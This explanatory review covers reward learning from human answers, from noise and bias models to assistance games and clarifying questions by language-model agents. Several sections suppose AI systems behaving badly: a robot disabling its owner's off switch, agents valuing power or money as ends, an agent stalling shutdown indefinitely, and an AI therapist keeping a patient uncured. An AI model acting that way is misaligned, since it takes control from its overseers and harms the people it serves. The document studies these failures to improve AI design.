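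Suppose the cleaning robot asks its owner five times whether it should go round the rug or across it. Under her true reward, going round is better by 1 point. Under the only other candidate, crossing is better by 1 point. The robot starts at even odds, and each answer multiplies the odds in favour of one candidate by $e^{\beta}$. If she gives k more wrong answers than right ones, the robot's probability for the wrong reward is

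$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta k}}$$

Her real β is 0.5, so she picks the better route 62% of the time, and there is a 28% chance that most of her five answers are wrong. If three are wrong and two are right, a robot that assumes β = 0.5 is 62% sure of the wrong reward, but one that assumes β = 5 is 99.3% sure. Suppose both robots can take an action that gains 1 point under the wrong reward and loses 10 under the true one. The first robot expects to lose about 3.2 points, so it doesn't take the action, while the second expects to gain 0.9 and does.

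Guessing β too low does less damage. If she never made a mistake and the robot assumed β = 0.5, five answers would make it 92% sure of the true reward, so it would only need to ask more questions. Ghosal and colleagues prove that when the person makes no mistakes, the true reward is among the best-fitting candidates whatever β the robot assumes. When she makes a mistake, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. They recommend erring on the low side if there is no good estimate of β.

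The robot can estimate β by giving the person a reward function it already knows, asking her to answer as though it were hers, and finding the β that best fits her answers. In simulated gridworlds, a robot that did this with four reward functions and five questions for each learned roughly as well as one that knew the true β. When the person was very unreliable, it learned much better than a robot that assumed β = 1.

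A low β doesn't protect the robot from mistakes that mostly point the same way. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Linda, an outspoken woman who cared about social justice as a student. Most people judge her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. If people answer a question wrongly three times out of four, a robot that assumes any positive β will eventually become certain of the wrong answer. In the rug example, a robot that assumed β = 0.5 would typically be 99.3% sure of the wrong answer after 20 answers.

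Horter and colleagues give each answer its own β. A language model estimates the probability D that the chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias, and then

$$\beta = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(\theta - D)}}$$

where θ is the threshold at which an answer starts to lose weight and k sets how sharply it does so. With θ = 0.5 and k = 10, an answer that is 90% likely to reflect a bias gets a β of 0.02 and hardly counts. Somebody who sees through the Linda question keeps nearly full weight, because the method judges her answer and not the question. In the main tests, the training data favoured the biased answer three times as often as the correct one. Models trained with the adjusted β were significantly less likely to prefer biased answers than models trained without it. However, these were test questions designed to trigger known biases. A judge would find it much harder to spot a biased answer about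 where somebody wants her old clothes.

An agent can also misjudge a person's reward by treating a systematic habit as noise. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a person who looks at most four steps ahead, so she walks to a small nearby reward without seeing the larger one further away. A robot that assumes she is nearly rational concludes that the distant reward can't be much better. In the paper, wrongly assuming noisy choice with β = 10 hurt the robot's learning far more than changing the kind of irrationality did.

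### Answers given with limited attention

People may split evenly between two options because the options are about equally good, or because one is much better in a way that they don't notice. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models this with the log-odds of picking the first option, the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of picking the second:

$$\ell = \eta + \beta\,\Delta$$

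Here Δ is how much better the person would find the first option after careful thought, and β now measures how much attention she gives this comparison. The default η covers influences such as a tendency to choose whichever option comes first. With no default, an even split might mean that either Δ or β is zero.

Xing gives an example in which most people answer each question correctly and the agent still learns the wrong ranking. Suppose there are three holiday plans, and people who thought carefully would rate A at 2, B at 1 and C at 0. B is obviously better than C, so 88% of people choose B over C. A's advantages are in the small print, so only 60% choose A over B, and only 60% choose A over C. The standard method gives each plan one score and fits the scores to all three percentages at once. B's large win over C raises B's score enough that the method ranks B above A.

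More answers of the same kind can't fix this. Xing proves that if attention and defaults can vary freely between questions, the same set of answers fits *any* ranking. Even if the robot knows how much attention she pays and she has no default, it may need an enormous number of answers. To tell which of two options is better with at most a 5% chance of error, it needs at least

$$n \ge \frac{3.24}{(\beta\delta)^2}$$

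answers, where δ is the size of the gap. If βδ is 0.1, that is 324 answers. If she pays a tenth as much attention, it is 32,400.

Xing looked for signs of this in votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two language models. In 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models, 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds didn't fit any single set of scores, compared with 2.5% expected by chance (p = 0.008). Uneven attention could cause this, but Xing acknowledges that combining votes from different people on different topics could too.

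Response times might help an agent estimate how large the difference between two options is. Xing analysed an older experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. A single choice carried almost no information about the size of the difference (0.0001 bits), but the time it took carried 0.035 bits. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Judging angles is very different from judging a robot's plans, though, and a person who never notices a problem may also answer quickly.

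A robot can also ask the person to focus on one feature. When the robot built by Merker and colleagues does this, it sets β to zero for all the others. Averaged over 20 simulated set-ups, their edited prior alone did 13.0% better than the standard method after five questions and 11.3% better after ten. Adding the explanation had mixed effects. When the robot was unsure about only one feature, the quality of the learned reward peaked after a few questions and then declined, because the robot can't learn from answers about distance to people how to trade it off against distance to the laptop.

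In the user study, 12 participants answered ten questions for each of two tasks, in each of four conditions. Explanations improved the learned reward and reduced the reported workload, but participants didn't clearly prefer them. One said they liked balancing the features without that guidance. The robot also has to identify which feature to name, and the most serious problems may involve features its model doesn't include.

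### When every candidate is wrong

Bayes' rule compares the candidate reward functions only with each other. Their probabilities always add up to one, so with enough answers the posterior usually concentrates on the candidate that predicts the answers best, even if every candidate is wrong.

Suppose Alice would pay $2 to avoid a stop on a daytime flight and $8 to avoid one on an overnight flight. Her agent considers only two possibilities, that she would always pay $2 or that she would always pay $8. It asks her 12 times whether she would pay $5 extra for a nonstop flight, eight times about daytime flights and four times about overnight ones. She makes no mistakes, so she says no eight times and yes four times. With β = 0.5, each answer changes the odds by a factor of about 4.5, and the agent ends up 99.8% sure that she would always pay $2. It then buys an overnight flight with a stop to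 save $5, which leaves her $3 worse off.

The agent treats her four answers about overnight flights as mistakes. Four mistakes don't look suspicious, because the agent expects about two in 12 answers, and four or more would occur about one time in six. Only a designer who thinks to check might notice that all the supposed mistakes concern overnight flights.

The same thing happened on a larger scale when Mindermann and colleagues let their agent consider only linear rewards although the true one was nonlinear. The agent's uncertainty fell, but its regret stayed high. Such an agent sees no value in asking more questions and little reason to wait for anybody's approval. Cautious planning doesn't help either, because the remaining candidate rewards agree with each other. Every safeguard that relies on uncertainty therefore fails together, and the agent's own probabilities don't reveal the error.

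*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) finds that, under certain conditions, small errors in the model of the person lead to only small errors in the learned reward. But *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026), a theoretical paper about learning with a wrong model, includes an example in which an arbitrarily small error abruptly changes the learner's long-run beliefs. So a designer can't assume that an agent is safe just because its model is close to the truth.

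### Why everyday questions reveal little about power

Even when the true reward is on the list, the answers may not single it out. In a comparison between two trajectories A and B, a weighted-sum reward affects the answer only through

$$w \cdot \big(\phi(A) - \phi(B)\big)$$

where φ lists the features of each trajectory. If a feature has the same value in both, its weight is multiplied by zero and the answer reveals nothing about it.

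Suppose one feature in the reward function is whether the owner can still reach the robot's off switch. The robot asks her about rugs, flights and dinner, and she can reach the switch under every option. Because this feature never differs between the options, even ten thousand answers won't change the robot's probabilities for its weight, unless the robot's prior links that weight to the weights of other features.

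In this way, an agent could learn somebody's tastes in detail and still not know whether she minds losing control of it. Its behaviour then depends on how it plans. If the weight averages zero in its prior and it maximises expected reward, it will disable the switch for any gain, however small. If it plans for the worst case, it will leave the switch alone, as the cautious robot in Lavaland avoided lava. The agent is at least actually uncertain here, so caution and questions can still work, unlike when every candidate reward is wrong.

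The robot can also learn to value power because of a coincidence in the questions. Suppose that in every question, the option with the cleaner flat also gives the robot keys to more rooms, always in the same proportion. She always picks the cleaner flat. The robot can learn only the sum of the weights on cleanliness and keys from her answers, so if its priors for the two are similar, it gives some weight to each. It will then seek keys even when they have nothing to do with cleaning.

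The obvious remedy is to ask her about power directly, using simulated situations in which the robot could take control. Most people could easily answer a question about hiding their car key, but they would find it harder to judge a plan that gave the robot slightly more authority each month, because each step would look harmless. In Xing's terms, the gap is large but attention is low, so her answers might suggest that she doesn't mind the robot gaining authority.

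### Means that turn into ends

People often choose things they don't value for their own sake. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) opens with Alice choosing vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and want to be healthy. If she dislikes them, an assistant that assumes she likes them will cook more vegetables when it should look for healthier ice cream.

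The mistake arises when a person compares two short pieces of behaviour and considers what each would lead to. Marklund and colleagues assume that she judges a piece of behaviour h by

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t) + V^*(s_T)$$

The sum is the reward she gets along the way, and V*(s_T) is the future reward she expects from the state she ends up in, compared with the average. The standard method assumes that she considers only the sum. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the method learns the value function instead of the reward function if all the comparisons are between single steps. With longer pieces, it learns a mixture of the two.

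The main example from Marklund and colleagues has three states, which we can describe as an ordinary week, a week of overtime and a week of holiday. We use their numbers. An ordinary week is worth 0 to Alice, and in each one there is a one-in-fifteen chance that she can do overtime the next week. She dislikes overtime (−1), but it pays for a holiday the week after (+20), and then her life goes back to normal. If she takes the overtime whenever she can, each cycle lasts 17 weeks on average and brings 19 points, or about 1.1 per week.

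Suppose her assistant has learned that overtime is worth 2 points. It calculates that the cycle earns 1.3 points per week and that overtime every week earns 2, so it arranges for her to work overtime forever. This is worth −1 per week to her, the worst possible average. A mix of 87% her true reward function and 13% the value function is enough to cause this. If the assistant learned the value function itself, it would rate a week of overtime at 16.8 and a holiday at 18.9.

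Marklund and colleagues expect trouble where the best states are hard to revisit and useful but unpleasant states are easy to revisit. They cite an earlier experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to get past a ladder to reach a key. An agent that had learned its reward from people climbed to the top rung and stayed there. They also describe a hypothetical AI therapist that keeps a patient practising short periods without washing her hands but never cures her, because a cured patient would stop coming. They prove that this mistake leads to the worst possible outcome only in the three-state example, and they leave the question of how common the problem is in practice to later work.

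An agent seems especially likely to make this mistake about money and influence. People choose them constantly, mostly for what they lead to, and can usually keep accumulating them after reaching the goal they wanted them for. An agent that learned from such choices might value them as ends. This source of power-seeking would differ from instrumental convergence, in which an agent seeks power only as long as it helps with something else. It also wouldn't fade as the agent became surer of its reward, because the agent would be sure that the reward included power. Whether the agent gathered money for itself or for its owner would depend on how its features described whose money it was.

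Marklund and colleagues make a similar argument about shutdown. If a person wants an agent to shut down, each step towards shutdown has value to her. An agent that mistakes this value for reward may keep taking preparatory steps and never finish, because it can't collect more reward once it is off.

Reward queries may have an advantage here. If the robot shows its owner everything that a candidate reward leads to, including the holiday, she has less to predict herself. But the benefits of money and influence often come years later, long after the end of any simulation she would be willing to watch.

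### Is there a true reward to find?

All these methods assume that the person has a true reward function, even if it is complicated. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) argues that the person may not have one. It draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. A reward function gives every outcome a number, so it ranks any two outcomes or scores them equally. If Berlin is right, some conflicts between values have no correct ranking for an agent to discover. An agent in an assistance game can be unsure which reward function a person has, but it can't represent the possibility that the person has none.

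One reply is that an agent can keep several objectives separate and rule out a plan only if another is better on one objective and at least as good on the rest. Spizzirri accepts that this is an improvement but objects that the agent still has to choose among the remaining plans. It must weigh the objectives against each other, choose arbitrarily, or ask a person every time, and Spizzirri thinks asking every time is impractical on a large scale. For a household robot, asking about the hard cases seems a reasonable compromise, since people also have to make such choices without a formula.

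Another reply is that the agent could learn how people want to resolve conflicts between their values. Spizzirri answers that these higher-level preferences can conflict too. Moral realists, who believe in objective moral facts, could say that the agent should estimate those facts. But realists disagree about what the facts are, and records of people's choices don't show which realists are right. Constructivists think that moral truths come from a rational procedure, so a designer could build in the procedure and let the agent work out the values, but she would first have to choose among several competing procedures.

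People also disagree with each other. Suppose one flatmate always wants the window open and the other always wants it shut. If the robot pools their answers, the answers split evenly and the best-fitting β is zero, so the robot concludes that the household answers at random, although each flatmate is consistent. Giving each person a separate reward function solves this, but somebody still has to decide how much weight to give each person.

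Finally, people's values change, and a designer can allow for this by programming the robot to expect preferences to drift. If the robot assumes a 1% chance each week that its owner's preference between two options has flipped, then half a year after being certain of that preference, it is only about 80% sure and has a reason to ask again. Spizzirri agrees that continual updating is a step in the right direction but considers it insufficient, because new data changes the robot's estimates but not its concepts. For example, a designer might define consent as explicit approval. Years later, people may approve almost anything the robot proposes because they have become attached to it. The robot could ask for their approval every day and never find out that approval no longer means what it did. Spizzirri would prefer a system that can also revise its concepts, but leaves open whether anybody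 can build one.

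## How many questions does it take, and how far has the method been scaled?

Asking about rewards takes computing time as well as a person's time. The agent has to work out a policy for every candidate reward, track how likely each one is, and search for a question worth asking. A computer can do this in seconds for small problems, but exact calculation soon becomes impossible as the problem grows.

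### What grows fastest

The total computation needed for planning is the number of candidates multiplied by the computation needed for one plan. One plan takes a lot of computation when the state has many parts. For example, 20 objects that can each be in one of two places have over a million possible arrangements.

An exact posterior assigns a probability to every candidate reward, and the number of candidates grows exponentially with the number of features. If each weight can take ten values, six features give a million candidate rewards, as many as in most of the 2018 experiments. Twenty features give 10²⁰, which is far too many to list.

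The search for questions grows fastest when the agent plans several questions ahead. If it can choose among 500 questions with two answers each, it has 1,000 question-answer pairs to consider for the next question. Each further question multiplies this by 1,000, so looking five questions ahead means considering 10¹⁵ sequences. By comparison, an extra feature multiplies the size of the posterior by only ten. Most methods therefore look one question ahead and build each question greedily.

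Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Which Rewards Matter?*, studied a similar search, in which they could label only B of the S states in a dataset without rewards. Trying every set of B states takes on the order of S^B evaluations, while a greedy search, which repeatedly adds the most useful state, takes about B × S. With 100 states and 10 labels, that is about 17 trillion evaluations compared with 1,000, and each one involves training a policy and measuring its performance. The greedy search was close to optimal in many of their tests, but the labels came from simulated environments, not people.

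The number of answers needed grows much more slowly. A yes-or-no answer conveys at most one bit, so at best it halves the number of candidates. Telling apart a million equally likely candidates takes at least 20 answers, and telling apart 10²⁰ takes at least 67. Going from six features to 20 multiplies the size of the exact posterior by 10¹⁴ but adds only 47 answers to the minimum. Still, the person's time can easily be the limit in practice, because computers keep getting faster while people take as long as ever to answer.

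The agent needs more answers if the person makes mistakes. A yes-or-no answer conveys at most 0.53 bits if the person is wrong 10% of the time, and at most 0.03 bits if she is wrong 40% of the time. At the 40% error rate, the agent needs about 18 answers to learn as much as it would from one answer at the 10% rate.

### Asking about behaviour that never happened

An agent that asks only about things it has done may have to cause an accident to find out that people dislike accidents. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, avoided this by letting the agent invent the behaviour it asks about. Their method, ReQueST, has three steps:

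1. The agent acts at random, without asking anyone anything, and trains a model of what situations look like and how its actions change them.
2. It uses the model to make up courses of behaviour. A person labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral, and a group of neural networks learns to predict the labels. The agent repeats this step until the predictions seem right.
3. It plans with the learned reward and starts work.

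To make up a course of behaviour τ, the agent maximises

$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau)$$

where p(τ) is how likely the model considers τ, and λ sets how realistic the behaviour has to be. J is one of four scores. The first favours behaviour that the networks disagree about, and the second favours behaviour that they expect to be very good. The person can then catch reward hacking before the agent does any, by pointing out that the supposedly good behaviour is bad. The third favours behaviour that the networks expect to be bad, and the fourth favours anything unlike the earlier examples.

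In one test, the agent had to reach a goal on a flat map without entering a trap. It trained near the goal and then started from the opposite corner, near the trap. ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe state, and its agent never entered one. Agents that asked only about behaviour in the training environment recognised none, and 75% of their runs failed.

The method depends on the model learned in the first step. The random exploration used to train it can be dangerous, although the agent can reuse the model for later tasks. The model also has to be able to represent the danger. That was easy on the map, where a situation was just a position and Reddy and colleagues set λ to zero, which let the agent ask about any position. In a car-racing game, where situations were images, the method worked best when the agent kept to behaviour that was possible according to the model. People can find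 unrealistic images hard to interpret, but a program answered all the questions in these experiments, so they don't show how well people would cope.

A household robot could ask its owner about hiding her car key only if it had a model that covered keys, cars, and what people do when they can't find their keys.

### Uncertainty about larger reward functions

If the reward function is a neural network with thousands of adjustable weights, the agent can't list every candidate reward function. It can instead approximate the posterior with a bell curve, which requires a best guess for each weight and a table of how the errors in each pair of weights vary together. For 5,000 weights, the table has 25 million entries.

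In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) let the network vary in only 200 directions, which shrinks the table to 40,000 entries. They usually found these directions by training the network on a small set of labelled comparisons. Each new answer then updates the bell curve once, with no need to go back over earlier answers.

They tested it on 12 simulated control tasks, including walking robots, mazes, and a robot hand twirling a pen. Across these tasks, after 60 comparisons, it predicted new preferences at least as well as four other ways of representing uncertainty in neural networks. The method was about five times as fast as training several separate networks. Choosing questions by information gain did at least as well as choosing at random for all five methods, which wasn't true of the two other selection rules they tried.

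Those answers were synthetic. When Zhou and Biyik used crowdsourced answers from real people, none of the methods predicted them well. They attribute this to differences between the annotators, because a bell curve centred on one reward function can't represent several groups who want different things. Most of the networks were also small, with two layers of 64 units, and Zhou and Biyik don't know whether the method would work for reward models as large as those used with language models.

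Some questions take much longer to answer than a comparison on a screen. To compare two settings of an exoskeleton, a powered frame that helps people move, somebody has to wear it and try both. Its designers may not know what a setting will do to her body or which effects she cares about. The method in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* learns both together. It picks the setting that should teach it most about comparisons that are still too close to call, including what it will learn about her body. With 30 simulated users, the researchers counted how many comparisons it took to predict preferences with 10% error:

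| How the agent chose what to try | Comparisons | Time at 2 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 958 | 32 hours |
| By information gain, one step ahead | 563 | 19 hours |
| By the new rule | 413 | 14 hours |

Even 14 hours is a lot to ask of anyone, but most of that time goes to fine distinctions. On test questions where the options differed at least moderately, the new rule reached the same accuracy after about 50 comparisons, or under two hours.

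Every rule needed more comparisons with noise, but active selection then saved a larger share of them. Plain information gain was less reliable when users cared about many outcomes at once. With the largest number of outcomes tested, it needed more comparisons than random choice, while the new rule still needed fewer. Nobody has yet tried the method on real users.

Repeated planning is a separate obstacle. Many Bayesian methods have to solve a planning problem for each reward function they consider. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, get round this by working backwards. Let Q*(s, a) be the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and behaves optimally afterwards. Then

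$$R(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\big]$$

If an action is worth 10 points in total and what follows is worth 9 after discounting, the action itself must earn 1 point. Computing rewards from Q* takes only this subtraction, while computing Q* from rewards requires solving the whole planning problem. The method therefore represents uncertainty about Q* and derives uncertainty about the reward from it. It learns from demonstrations instead of answers, and in these experiments programs provided the demonstrations.

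The new method was well calibrated on 100 gridworlds small enough for a slow but accurate method to provide a reference. Its 90% intervals contained the true reward 90% of the time, compared with 52% for an earlier fast method. It also learned to play two Atari games from raw images about as well as a leading method that doesn't maintain a posterior.

However, a cautious planner needs accurate probabilities for rare, bad cases, where the approximation was weakest. When Bajgar and colleagues planned for the worst tenth of cases, the score in those cases rose only from 49.0 to 49.7, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best policy scores 100 under the true reward. The average score fell from 106 to 90. (Scores can exceed 100 because they are averages over the reference posterior.) The Atari games have no accurate posterior to check against, so we don't know how accurate the method's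 uncertainty estimates are at that scale.

### An assistant with 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals

Earlier work on assistance games used fewer than 20 possible goals. *AssistanceZero* describes an assistant for a building task with over 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, set in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft. A person builds a house from blocks, following a plan that the assistant can't see. The assistant can place and break blocks too. The two share a reward, gaining one point for each correct placement or removal and losing one for each wrong one.

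If all these houses were equally likely, telling them apart would take at least 1,329 yes-or-no answers. The assistant learns by watching the person build, without asking any questions. It can start helping early because some jobs require little knowledge of the plan. For example, once the person has outlined the foundation, the assistant can dig it out without knowing what the roof will look like.

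The assistant is based on AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go by searching through possible sequences of moves. That kind of search requires predicting what each move leads to and what it is worth. Here both depend on a plan the assistant can't see, so a neural network predicts them from what has happened so far. One part of the network predicts the person's next action. Another gives the probability of each of ten block types in each of the 1,100 cells, which takes 11,000 numbers instead of a list of 10⁴⁰⁰ houses. Two more parts suggest promising actions and estimate the remaining reward. The search is needed mainly during training, since the finished assistant did just as well without it.

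The researchers first compared AssistanceZero with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that learns directly from the rewards. Early in training, PPO mostly lost points when it touched blocks, so it learned to do almost nothing. The best version of PPO built 7% of the house, while AssistanceZero built 27% and cut the simulated person's actions from 200 to 158.

One attempt to help PPO rewarded the assistant only for its own actions. This reduced the noise, but it also removed the shared reward that was supposed to keep the assistant's goals aligned with the person's. The researchers warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might then gain by preventing the person from acting so that it could place the blocks itself.

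Training the assistant also required a realistic simulated person. A program trained to build nearly optimally, with some randomness as in the β formula, finished 79% of a house in three minutes, whereas real people finished 25%. A program that combined planning with imitation of 18 recorded building sessions by five people finished 26%.

They then compared AssistanceZero with two assistants trained more like today's language models. One predicted what the person would do next and acted when it was confident, like an autocomplete tool. The other also learned to imitate an expert human assistant. When helping the improved simulated person, these two saved about five actions out of 245, while AssistanceZero saved about 65.

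Real people also found AssistanceZero helpful. Each participant built the same house five times: once for practice, then once alone and once with each of three assistants, in random order. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for an expert human. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. After a participant broke one or two misplaced blocks, it would break the others.

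This is good evidence that an agent can act usefully while unsure which of a vast number of goals is correct. It is weaker evidence against current training methods, because the researchers didn't compare the assistant with one trained by full reinforcement learning from human feedback. They thought people would struggle to judge single moves, such as a step to the left. The task also had no off switch, so it couldn't show whether the assistant would accept being switched off.

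### Reward models for language models

Developers of language models have scaled learning from comparisons much further, but usually without keeping a posterior. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the standard process. An annotator picks the better of two answers to the same prompt. The developers take a pretrained language model and replace its output layer with one that produces a single score. They adjust this scoring model to make the annotators' choices as likely as possible under the two-option formula from the flight example, with β set to 1 and Δ as the difference between the two answers' scores. They then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

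The result is a *point estimate*, the one reward function that fits best. It doesn't record which other reward functions fit almost as well. Its predicted probabilities describe how people's choices vary, not uncertainty about the reward. Suppose a reward model predicts that 60% of people will prefer the first answer. A posterior could make the same prediction by giving equal weight to two candidate rewards, one under which 90% would prefer it and one under which 30% would. Asking one person which answer they prefer would then yield about 0.3 bits of information about the reward. With a point estimate, the calculated information gain of every question is zero because there is only one candidate.

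To choose comparisons actively, developers therefore have to add some measure of uncertainty. One option is to train several reward models and ask about the answers they disagree on. Another is to calculate how much a comparison would narrow down the weights in the last layer. For a single feature, this is

$$p(1-p)\,(\Delta\phi)^2$$

where p is the predicted chance that the annotator prefers the first answer, and Δφ is how much the two answers differ on the feature. A comparison with p = 0.95 is worth about a fifth as much as one with p = 0.5 and the same difference in the feature. Two identical answers are worth nothing, so this rule avoids the mistake that volume removal makes. Developers can also choose the annotator along with the comparison, if they know who is reliable on which topics.

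In real models, the last layer alone may have thousands of features. A language model with 7 billion parameters can have 4,096, so a full table of uncertainty about their weights has about 17 million entries. The calculation also assumes that the current reward model is roughly right, and Liu and colleagues point out that nobody has fully studied how good this approximation is for deep networks.

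Active selection can give developers a better reward model for the same number of labels. But if they then train the language model on the single best-fitting reward function, they still get a fixed-reward agent, and uncertainty about the reward has affected only which questions the annotators saw.

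## Do today's language-model agents ask when they are unsure, and does it restrain them?

A language-model agent is a language model connected to tools such as a browser, an inbox or a code editor. Suppose a user tells the agent to move her to a later flight, and it replies, "Do you mean later the same day, or on a later date?" This question works much like a reward query. Each reading of "later" corresponds to a reward function that favours different bookings, and the agent uses her answer to choose between the two reward functions.

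A language-model agent may ask a clarifying question because its developer trained it to, which doesn't require it to have probabilities over reward functions. If the people rating its answers preferred that it clarify a vague request first, reward-model training would make it do so more often. The model would then tend to ask in situations like those in training, whether or not the user's answer mattered.

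Agents also ask about things other than what the user wants. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) separates asking for a missing fact, such as which of two files the user means, from asking for permission, such as whether to delete a file permanently. An agent may need permission even when it knows every relevant fact. Asking for permission is therefore closer to waiting in the off-switch game than to a reward query.

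### Asking when the answer is worth it

Some researchers have added explicit probabilities to language-model agents. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, treat a conversation as an assistance game in which only the user knows what she means. Their method, REVOIR, works as follows in its question-answering version:

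1. A language model proposes five things the user might mean and scores how well each fits the conversation. The scores, scaled to add up to one, serve as probabilities.
2. It writes five possible questions and simulates the user's answer to each one under each meaning.
3. It updates the probabilities after each simulated answer and estimates how good its response would then be.
4. It asks the best question if the expected improvement is worth more than the user's effort in reading and answering it. Otherwise it responds straight away.

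One of their test questions is who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, which could mean the 1947 film or the 1994 remake. Suppose the agent gives the older film a probability of 0.7, a correct answer earns 1 point, and asking a question loses 0.1 points. The expected score is 0.7 for answering immediately and 0.9 for asking first, so the agent asks. If the user can correct a wrong answer, also for a loss of 0.1 points, the expected score for answering immediately rises to 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.97, because the user needs to correct the agent only 30% of the time, so the agent should answer first. This reasoning is fine for film trivia, but it would be dangerous if the agent wrongly assumed that the user would notice a mistake and be able to undo it.

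Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared REVOIR with several other methods, including ReAct, a standard design in which a model alternates between written reasoning and actions. On ambiguous questions, with the small model Llama-3.1-8B, REVOIR mainly reduced the number of questions asked. It scored 0.54 out of 1 for correctness, the same as ReAct, but asked 1.9 questions per conversation compared with ReAct's 3.8. When users could correct the answer, REVOIR's questions fell from 5.2 to 2.4 at one of the more lenient penalty settings, while ReAct's rose from 3.8 to 4.5.

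The gains were larger in a simulated kitchen, where the agent cooked for someone with hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions. Part of this advantage came from showing REVOIR examples of other users' preferences. Without them, it satisfied about 50%, roughly the same as an agent that always asked, but with one eleventh of the questions.

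Reasoning for longer didn't make ordinary agents better at asking questions. GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions at any reasoning setting above "low", and its answers did not consistently improve. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues report similar trends in other reasoning models and suggest that the extra reasoning goes into composing a better answer. But more reasoning can't reveal which film the user had in mind.

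Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite was an exception to REVOIR's success. It gave long answers that covered several meanings at once, and these scored better than every method that asked questions. The scoring didn't penalise length, and listing both actors is arguably a reasonable response to the Santa question. An agent that acts can't cover several meanings this way, since it can't both delete a file and keep it.

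A language model played the users in all these tests. Nine people checked a sample of conversations, and in 72 of 89 cases they agreed with the simulated user about whether the final answer was satisfactory.

### Weighing the stakes

Many agents ask until their confidence passes a fixed threshold, which ignores how much a mistake would matter. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested an alternative in which the agent asks only when the expected gain in points is larger than the deduction for asking. They used two guessing games, in which the agent earned 1 point for identifying an animal from a list of 100 and 10 points for identifying a disease from a list of 15. If a question deducts 0.05 points and makes the agent 3 percentage points more likely to be right, the answer raises the expected score by 0.03 points in the animal game and 0.3 in the medical one, so the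 agent should ask only about the disease. In one of the paper's examples, the agent did keep asking about a disease for several rounds after a confidence threshold would have stopped it.

They also tested the method on recommending flights and on shopping from vague instructions, using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. It matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. It scored 5.01 on the guessing games with Gemini and a penalty of 0.05 per question, while the best alternative scored 3.65.

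When the penalty for each question was 0.20, however, it scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked would have scored 0. An agent with accurate probabilities shouldn't lose points on average by asking, because it asks only when it expects to gain. The model probably overestimated how much the answers would help. Dong and colleagues did find that the models' stated probabilities were less accurate for diseases than for animals. So a language-model agent's explicit probabilities can be wrong in ways that affect when it asks.

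### Asking the user or checking the world

If the user wants a later flight, only she can say what "later" means, but the agent can look up her booking number itself. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, built a system called PROUR that tries to tell these cases apart. It imagines K versions of the user's goal and works out the probabilities of its next action under each one, $p_k$. With $\bar p$ as the average of these distributions and H as entropy, it calculates

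$$\text{user-side} = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} H(p_k), \qquad \text{world-side} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} H(p_k)$$

Suppose the user's goal has two possible versions. If the agent would certainly search today's flights under one and tomorrow's under the other, the user-side uncertainty is one bit and the world-side uncertainty is zero, so it should ask the user. If it is equally unsure between the same two bookings under both versions, the user-side uncertainty is zero and the world-side uncertainty is one bit, so it should check the airline's records.

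Li and colleagues tested PROUR on simulated customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline. With a small model, Qwen3-8B, the basic agent completed 17.4% of tasks, the best earlier method 23.6%, and PROUR 28.2%. A version of PROUR that could only ask the user completed 25.2%, and one that could only check the world completed 22.9%. PROUR also raised the completion rate of a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, from 37.1% to 48.2%.

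They also classified 19,022 events from these tasks by where the missing information was. Only 10.9% concerned something the user knew, and the rest concerned facts such as the state of an order or the company's rules. The share may differ outside routine service tasks like these, but it suggests that much of an agent's uncertainty has nothing to do with its reward function and gives it no reason to ask a person. An agent with good search tools, like the robot that could read its owner's diary, has less reason to wait for a person.

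### What agents do on the job

Developers have published little data on how often deployed agents ask questions. The main source is a study by Anthropic, which measured how long its programming agent, Claude Code, works before it finishes, asks a question, or is interrupted. In 500,000 sessions, both questions and interruptions became more common as tasks got more complex, and questions increased faster, according to the study's figure captions as reproduced by MarketNews. A summary by Cosmic, a software vendor, reports that on the most complex goals Claude asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns, while people interrupted in 7.1%.

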